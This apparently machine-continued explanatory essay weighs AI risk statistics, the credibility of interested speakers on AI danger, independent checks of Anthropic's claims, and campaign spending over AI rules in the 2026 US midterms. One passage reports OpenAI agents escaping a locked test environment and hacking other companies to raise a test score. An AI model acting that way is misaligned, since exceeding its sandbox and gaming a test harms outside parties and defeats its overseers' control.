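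This correction worked better than most. Hao explained the error, published the new text and the arithmetic, sent the change to her publisher and thanked Masley, who added a note to his article praising her. An author who wanted the number only for its effect would have had little reason to do any of this. WIRED (2025) covered the error, so some people who had not read the book heard about it.

The description of a July 2026 podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) later overstated the correction. It says the podcast will explain why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". The book's error concerned one planned data centre, and the figure that was off by a factor of 1,000 was for the town's water use. The figure for AI's water use was the one Google had reported.

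The MIT Sloan School of Management handled its mistake differently. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) studied more than 2,800 attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The paper stated that 80.83% of the attacks in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" (quoted in *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*).

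That sentence is about the attackers and doesn't specify what they did with AI. Suppose four gangs carry out 81% of all attacks, and each of them once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note. The sentence would be true even if AI had never helped anyone break into a computer. But the paper's subtitle already called 80% of the attacks "AI-Driven", and an MIT Sloan blog post said that 80% of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence". In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

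Security researchers who then read the paper found little in it to support even the narrower sentence. Kevin Beaumont, who investigates such attacks for a living, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that it listed Emotet, malicious software that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that attackers mostly got in with stolen passwords or through devices nobody had updated. He was describing attacks up to 2025, so his evidence doesn't show how criminals use AI now.

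MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, announced that a revised version was coming. The school was no longer publishing the number under its name, but readers still had no better one. Anyone who looked for the source after reading Sivesind's article would have found the page missing, whereas Hao's readers could see what the error was and how large it was.

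### Lost denominators, swapped questions and dropped qualifiers

The same few distortions appear in nearly all these cases. One is dropping the denominator, so that half of the 162 people who answered one question become "half of AI researchers". Another is using the wrong denominator, as Sundin did by dividing those 162 answers by the number of people the team had invited. Readers can often catch these mistakes by asking how many people answered the survey and how many of them saw the question.

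A swapped question is harder to catch, because anyone who looks up the number will find that it is correct. Gizmodo's report on the 2023 survey, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The survey's median was 5% for the plain question, but 10% for the question about losing control. IFLScience kept the right question but called 5% the mean, when the mean was 16.2%. The panel's vote share, the UCL team's "most worries" and the gangs that used AI all went through the same kind of change, with each number presented as the answer to a question that had not been asked.

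Dropped qualifiers are usually short, like "or disempowerment", "most" and "best matching", but removing any of these changes the claim. Writers have ordinary reasons to cut them, since headlines are short and audiences are impatient. The cuts can favour either side. Dropping "or disempowerment" made the 2022 survey more frightening, while dropping "most" made the UCL survey more reassuring. Journalists didn't make all of these cuts. The forecasting institute dropped "most closely mirroring" from its own announcement, and the UCL team dropped "most" from the title of its summary.

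## Does a speaker's interest make a warning or a denial less credible?

Many people in this debate think their opponents mislead on purpose. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and posted that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims come from. He thinks the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else and now seems to believe it. Other people asked who was behind the critics.

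### Three accusations

The first accusation is that warnings about AI act as advertising for it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. In a post praising the essay, LeCun (2023) explained that the word covers work that magnifies a new technology's imagined dangers and feeds on its promoters' hype. So the original targets were critics, who help a company by taking its boasts at face value. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta's supposed "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can make people buy anything repeats what Meta would like its investors to think.

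Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* directed the charge at the people who sell AI. This version of the argument has three premises: a product that might kill everyone sounds powerful, customers and investors pay more for powerful AI, and the people giving the warnings sell AI. The conclusion is that they give the warnings to increase sales.

Another accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage. The argument is that a frightened government may let only a few trusted firms build advanced AI, that the largest firms are the most likely to be trusted, and that those firms are giving the warnings. Alexander calls this the most popular of the cynical stories.

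In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a related charge, but thinks the companies wanted weaker rules. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that talk of future catastrophe made those problems look small and let executives claim that only they could control what they had made. He points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium that March, but that none kept to it. In September von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech, and she later pushed to weaken the Act. This sequence fits his account, but it can't show that the warnings caused the weakening.

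A company might want strict rules for its rivals and voluntary ones for itself. But an accusation of self-interest is hard to test if strict rules, weak rules and no rules would all confirm it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) avoids this problem by arguing that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". That could be true even if everyone who gives a warning is sincere.

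People who dismiss AI risk are themselves accused of manufacturing doubt, which means deliberately exaggerating scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril describes how executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more evidence instead of fighting the scientific findings directly. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises: companies facing regulation gain when a danger looks unproven, asking for more research is easy and sounds responsible, and people with a stake in AI keep calling its dangers unproven.

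*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) comes closest to making this charge. After Coxon resigned, many Twitter accounts attacked people who warn about AI and called their concerns a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted these attacks because they want AI left unregulated, though he accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

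Kayser-Bril doesn't apply the tobacco model to AI catastrophe. He thinks AI companies do the opposite of what tobacco companies did, although experts for Meta and YouTube argued in litigation in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for harm. The tobacco comparison works best for cases like that. By 1953 scientists had evidence that cigarettes were harmful. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction, so people can doubt that it will without exaggerating the uncertainty.

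### When motive matters

Suppose an accuser is right that a speaker stands to gain. How much less should we believe the speaker? The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies a listener's earlier odds:

likelihood ratio = chance the speaker would say this if it were true ÷ chance they would say it if it were false

Suppose a chief executive gains whenever people think the company's next model is dangerously powerful. The executive has a 90% chance of calling the model dangerous if it is, and an 85% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so a listener who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that estimate to about 10.5% after hearing the warning.

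The executive's statement is almost no evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it either. A listener who lowers their estimate from 10% to 2% because "they're just selling something" has made a mistake. That drop would make sense only if the executive were much more likely to make the claim when it was false.

Coxon's case is different because speaking out probably cost him money. Alexander estimates that Coxon gave up millions of dollars in equity, and few people would do that for a claim they thought was false. This shows only that Coxon is sincere, and a listener also needs to know whether people in his position tend to be right.

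Suppose that researchers inside an AI company have a 60% chance of coming to believe in a danger if it is real. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a warning from one of them, depending on how often they come to believe in a danger that isn't real and how freely non-believers give the same warning:

| How readily non-believers give the warning | 20% believe in a false danger | 60% believe in a false danger |
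|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 1 |
| Half as readily as believers | 1.3 | 1 |
| As readily as believers | 1 | 1 |

A ratio of 3 would move a listener from 10% to 25%, and a ratio of 1.3 would move them to about 13%. Self-interest matters in the left-hand column because it gives non-believers a reason to speak. It makes no difference in the right-hand column, where the researchers would believe in the danger whether or not it existed, so their warnings would be honest but would provide no evidence of it.

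Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the warnings belong in the right-hand column. He says that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say and that this isn't just marketing. But he argues that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He also doubts that Coxon gave up much, since he expected Coxon to have another well-paid AI safety job within a week.

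If Karpf is right, a hundred sincere warnings from that community provide little more evidence than one. But he needs evidence that its members' beliefs don't respond to the facts. Their agreement isn't enough, because people who had all seen the same real danger would agree too. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, AI experts and company heads predicted the speed of AI progress better than the public did, which gives some reason to think that insiders do respond to the facts, at least on that subject. It doesn't show that they are equally good at predicting catastrophe.

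### Alexander's defence

Alexander thinks the accusations against people who warn about AI, including the charge that they want to distract from present harms, are "clearly false". He argues that experts without company ties are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a corporate plot of this kind would be very foolish.

He bases the first argument on the 2024 Expert Survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and on several well-known people. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time and put the chance of it destroying humanity between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, later put the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in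 equity.

These examples are self-selected, since a researcher who leaves a company feeling calm about AI has little reason to announce it. Some also come from the circles that Karpf describes. But neither objection weakens the survey much, because so many academics are very unlikely to have been repeating a company's message. The survey is therefore evidence against the claim that the industry made up the fear, though not against the claim that companies profit from a fear that other people share.

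The second argument is based on Amodei's history. In October 2013 he took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet, and according to Alexander, Amodei wasn't working in tech. He had no AI to sell, so in the table's terms, a non-believer in his position would have had little reason to say the same things. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking about how to make rival organisations cooperate on safety.

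This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, and it counts against Ball's idea that the industry imposed the story. Ball himself mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in a 2014 book and that the physicist Stephen Hawking regularly warned of it. But a long-held belief doesn't explain why someone voices it in a particular month or attaches a particular policy to it.

Alexander also retells a story from the *New Yorker* about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The story supports Alexander's picture of Amodei, but it also shows that people at one company can have very different motives, so evidence about one leader's sincerity doesn't apply to the others.

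Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish gets some support from an opponent, Kayser-Bril, who notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign that AI executives have found a radically new strategy, but it could equally be a sign that other industries avoid frightening the public because it is bad for business. Karpf reports that many smart people are hearing the warnings and concluding that someone should slow AI down or shut it down. A company is unlikely to want its advertising to have that effect.

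However, companies do foolish things, and the accusations could be true without a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives each saw how well the story worked than that they met in secret. Karpf cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who repeatedly points out that Sam Altman's talk of technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. The same claim can attract investors and alarm voters, and a speaker may care more about the investors.

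The best reply to Alexander is therefore that a sincere belief can still be commercially useful. Karpf thinks each company leader has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company building superintelligence first. Someone who believes that would feel a duty to win the race, but winning would also make him rich, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell which motivates him.

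In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares an openly domineering case for racing ahead with a plan that Alexander defended in another post. Under that plan, the more careful companies build the most powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before releasing it. Buterin finds the second plan far more thoughtful in tone, but thinks the two amount to almost exactly the same thing, because in both, the people who think they are the good side accelerate. If he is right, we can't conclude that the plan is safe just because the careful companies are sincere.

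Alexander has good evidence that the warnings are not lies. But "clearly false" is too strong for the weaker charge that companies believe in the danger and also use it to their advantage.

### The same test for people who dismiss the risk

Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and slower AI development would probably reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Amodei's warning nonsense, but given that interest, he would be about as likely to say so if Amodei were right as if he were wrong. The remark is therefore little evidence against the warning, and Huang's interest isn't evidence for it either. If he said that AI development had to slow down, that would be much more informative.

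LeCun's case is closer to Amodei's. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried about extinction. But LeCun was already praising the criti-hype essay in February 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. If Amodei gets credit for warning about AI before he had a company, LeCun should get some for dismissing the danger before he had his. He should get less, because Meta was already investing heavily in AI when it employed him, whereas Amodei had no such job in 2013.

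The accusations also weaken each other. If talk of extinction sells AI, an AI company founder who calls it nonsense is speaking against their own interest. If it drives away customers and invites regulation, so are the executives who warn of it. The effect can differ between companies, since a warning that hurts a firm selling chips may help a firm selling the most capable model. But an accuser still has to show which effect is larger for a particular speaker, and can't assume that whatever the speaker says is profitable.

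A speaker with no stake can still be wrong. The journalist Karl Bode has no obvious interest in an AI company's success. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he calls the extinction claim "completely unsubstantiated", mainly because there is no evidence that software is about to gain full human awareness. But in the posts that Ball quotes, Coxon warned of "self-improving superintelligence", which could be dangerous without being aware of anything, so Bode is refuting a different claim. He also writes that Altman and Musk "leveraged all the fear" to call for slower development. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the fear is justified.

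### Checking the claim itself

A speaker's motive matters only as long as listeners have to take the speaker's word. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations could use it. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" and objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. This was a fair complaint about the evidence, because Anthropic had an interest in the claim and most people at that point had only its word.

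Two months later the research group Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that Anthropic had praised together: finding software weaknesses and exploiting them. For exploitation, the group combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

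Epoch AI also worked out why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so any gap was hard to see.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect Mythos Preview's ability, or people may simply have been searching harder, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already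 very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

Anthropic's claim was therefore well supported for one skill and unproven for the other, which nobody could have worked out from the company's motives. Epoch AI took some of its scores from Anthropic's documents, but it also used tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise reports "a step up over previous frontier models", especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

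Sometimes a check shows that a company claimed too little. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, read the private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

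The understatement was numerically small, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates its AI's power whenever it can. It doesn't prove that the company was disinterested, since reporting a lower number can also delay awkward questions about a threshold. Anthropic could have had a motive to exaggerate or to understate, so an outsider who knew only that it had an interest couldn't have guessed whether its number was too high or too low.

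METR also estimated something slightly different, how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. Its estimate was that by October 2026 they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and left out the range and the type of task. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because an employee can feel much more productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

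But few outsiders can check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Readers therefore still have to judge a speaker's credibility, though the speaker is now METR.

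METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, although Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that it accepted free use of the company's models. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it a reason to be polite. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR has criticised the company more than once, which a group that only wanted to keep its access would be unlikely to do. One criticism was that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

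METR could also be biased the other way, if its staff already expected AI to speed up its own development and read the evidence accordingly. But its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is extreme, was surprised that the result had surprised METR.

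## Who campaigns over AI harm, and how?

METR published its estimate the week of the US midterm elections in November 2026. By then, campaigners for and against AI rules had spent more than $70 million on the elections, and each side had accused the other of running a paid influence campaign. The year's dispute had begun in July with a rather cautious letter.

### From a cautious letter to a "hoax"

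On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They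 asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

In a letter on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to work together. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

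Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days later. Within two days, 100 million people had seen his posts, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. He told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said in his public reply that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

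On Saturday 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk soon echoed him, according to *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report in RTL Today. Johnston describes their position more mildly, as support for developing ways to pace AI, which would not necessarily mean slowing down now.

President Trump answered on the Monday with six social media posts. He called it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He compared the fear to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a scam, but that comparison is not evidence about AI. He also wrote that the only guardrail anyone needed was a strong and smart president.

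Trump also asked why AI companies would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His own adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had made a conflicting claim in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules because they would help it, whereas Trump thinks they would ruin it.

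### Who was behind the backlash?

Johnston spent the following weeks trying to find out who was attacking the people who gave the warnings. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR. All nine had existed for a long time, but each spiked straight after Coxon's resignation.

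He concludes that an overlapping network of accounts produced and amplified much of the backlash. The network included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with ties to the AI industry, and Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against regulation and doesn't reveal its donors. It also included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House.

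This is useful evidence that people with a stake in unregulated AI were among the loudest critics, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Either coordination or thousands of annoyed people reading the same news could cause a spike in posts after a huge news story. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who think the fears are industry hype.

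Keyword searches look only for attacks the searcher already has in mind, and they can mistake a sarcastic post, or one that quotes an attack to reject it, for an attack. An AI tool can make the same mistakes faster. There is also no comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 50 loudest critics had ties to the industry or the White House. If 30 of the 50 loudest accounts on any AI topic also had such ties, the result would only show who talks about AI on Twitter. Running the same search on accounts that spread the warnings would help to show whether such ties are more common among the critics.

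Johnston, too, had taken a side before he collected the posts, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the count. He founded The Midas Project, a watchdog group that aims to "counter corporate propaganda" and advocates responsible AI development. The group takes no direct contributions from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. In July he told Nolan that the agreement behind the employees' letter was a warning people should heed.

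His nine categories also mix insults with arguments. One of them, the view that existing liability law can do the job of new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument no matter who amplifies it, and serious people hold something like it. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence rather than one thing to regulate, and that existing rules, with some changes, can cover those uses.

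Lind overstates one of his supporting cases, though. He presents Lina Khan, the antitrust regulator under President Biden, as agreeing with Trump that existing laws are enough. In the post he quotes, Khan wrote that prosecutors already have the power to charge AI companies, but she did not oppose new rules, adding that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcement.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) fits Johnston's description better. In its summary, the foundation compares AI safety experts to a "censorship industry", and objects that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its funding from the federal government. None of this bears on whether METR measured anything correctly, but it is somewhat more relevant to some proposed laws that would put outside evaluators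 inside AI companies. People are entitled to ask who those evaluators are before giving them access, as they would with a judge or a bank inspector.

### The money that both sides report

Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. They can't coordinate with candidates and must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

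Leading the Future runs the largest such network on AI. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants a single federal law to override state AI laws.

Some of the opposing money also comes from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates in favour of binding rules, and Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs. A newer group, Guardrails Alliance, draws on tech workers and teachers' unions. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that it had raised $11.7 million by October. The AI industry is therefore divided over these campaigns. OpenAI's president funded the side opposing Anthropic's,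 and some OpenAI employees gave money to oppose the candidates their own president was helping.

The choice of figure can easily make either side look richer. *The Influence Machine* gives the total that donors had given or promised to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, give what the group had spent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also counts the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs.

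| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and promises to Leading the Future | Over $140 million | *The Influence Machine* |
| Leading the Future's spending to mid-October | $28.4 million | Hashim and Irwin |
| Super PACs against strict AI rules, spending to 6 November | $27.9 million | Gage |
| Super PACs for strict AI rules, spending to 6 November | $44.4 million | Gage |
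| Safety groups and individual donors, spending to mid-October | $48 million | Curi |
| Crypto and AI super PACs together | $250 million | White |

Supporters of regulation spent about 1.6 times as much as opponents, based on the third and fourth rows. This comparison is fair because both figures count spending over the same period. Comparing the first row with the fourth would misleadingly suggest that opponents had three times as much money. The two $28 million figures must count slightly different things, since the later one is smaller. AI groups account for only $72.3 million in Gage's totals, so most of White's $250 million is probably crypto money.

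Leading the Future spent less than people expected partly because its support weakened. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI staff. Hashim and Irwin report that the group took in no new donations in the third quarter, and that a spokesman for Ron Conway, another big donor, said Conway regretted giving. They clearly enjoy telling this story, and they mention that their own publication's reporting helped stir up the OpenAI staff, but the donations are in public filings.

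Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving because of Leading the Future. He feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would scare politicians into silence. If other donors felt the same way, the group's money prompted some of the donations to its opponents.

A large share of the spending went to one New York congressional primary, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Sledge (2026) analysed the FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's part at $8.2 million. If both counts cover the same spending, about $13 million was spent in support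 of Bores, who lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, later supported "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so it is unclear what Leading the Future gained from its spending.

Many of the ads had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First also had separate super PACs for the two parties. Voters could look up who paid for such an ad, but the ad itself gave them little reason to think it was about AI rules.

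### Who won?

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that after the vote, Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had picked. But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, while its Democrats won. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, and candidates' party explains these results at least as well as their views on AI.

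The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, which spent money *against* candidates. Gage gives their record as "11 for 11". Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets between them, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine already had a 90% chance of losing in such a bad year for the party, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time without any AI campaigning. That figure would be higher if the races tended to go the same way. Gage herself says the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

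Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Party matters less in these votes, so they are better evidence that many people dislike what the AI industry is building. They aren't evidence that people fear extinction, since someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity it uses.

### The money that is harder to trace

American advocacy nonprofits usually don't have to name their donors, so people call their spending "dark money". Both sides use such nonprofits. Guardrails Alliance's $11.7 million is split between a super PAC and a nonprofit. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is public knowledge, but voters can't learn from that who else gave.

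Disclosed money can also be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny reports that Sledge found Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't answer Sledge's request for comment.

The clearest cases of concealment involve paid online posts. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, hired a marketing agency that offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video about the threat from China's AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A member of the agency's staff said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. To viewers, the videos would have looked like a lifestyle creator's personal opinion. Build American AI was paying people to spread fear of Chinese AI while fellow opponents of AI rules accused others of fearmongering for money.

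Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a longer campaign, in which more than 80 influencers on X (formerly Twitter) probably took money over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling chips to China, which seems inconsistent with the TikTok videos. Most of the posts carried no sign of payment, but one was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action. The uncertainty about the payments and Model Republic's ownership by Johnston's Midas Project are both reasons for caution, but this is still closer to proof of a hidden campaign than anything in the count of 10,000 posts.

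Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that a company filing shows two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are executives at Craft Ventures, the firm David Sacks founded. That links the group closely to Sacks, though it doesn't show that he directs it.

Critics of the industry sometimes overstate such links. In the headline of *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the Tech Oversight Project accuses the super PAC of paying for calls to violence, but the article describes the anonymous accounts as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. That link is much less direct, and someone who saw only the headline would believe something much worse than the article supports.

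On the other side, Sacks claimed in November 2025 that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025). Warnings about AI do have rich supporters. Curi writes that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has long funded AI safety groups, has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Crozier (2026) presents the same connection as an accusation in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The point about independence is fair, and when several such groups give a warning, it matters how many of them share a funder. But a shared funder doesn't mean that Anthropic chooses what the groups publish.

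Humans First grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety had set up, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, though it looks like a home-grown campaign by Trump supporters against "Big Tech billionaires". Amy Kremer, who helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, spoke for the campaign. She told the newspaper that the idea was great in theory but was never going to work, because left and right operate too differently. People who joined would have had trouble guessing where the campaign came from, which is also the complaint about the influencers, but nobody has shown that Humans First paid people to pretend to hold an opinion.

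Coxon faced a similar charge on 24 September, when the news outlet Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety figures, had booked his interviews. He had said he wasn't working with outside organisations. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) copies it in a forum post. The next day, Smith (2026) used the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, in which "receipts" suggests documents rather than unnamed sources.

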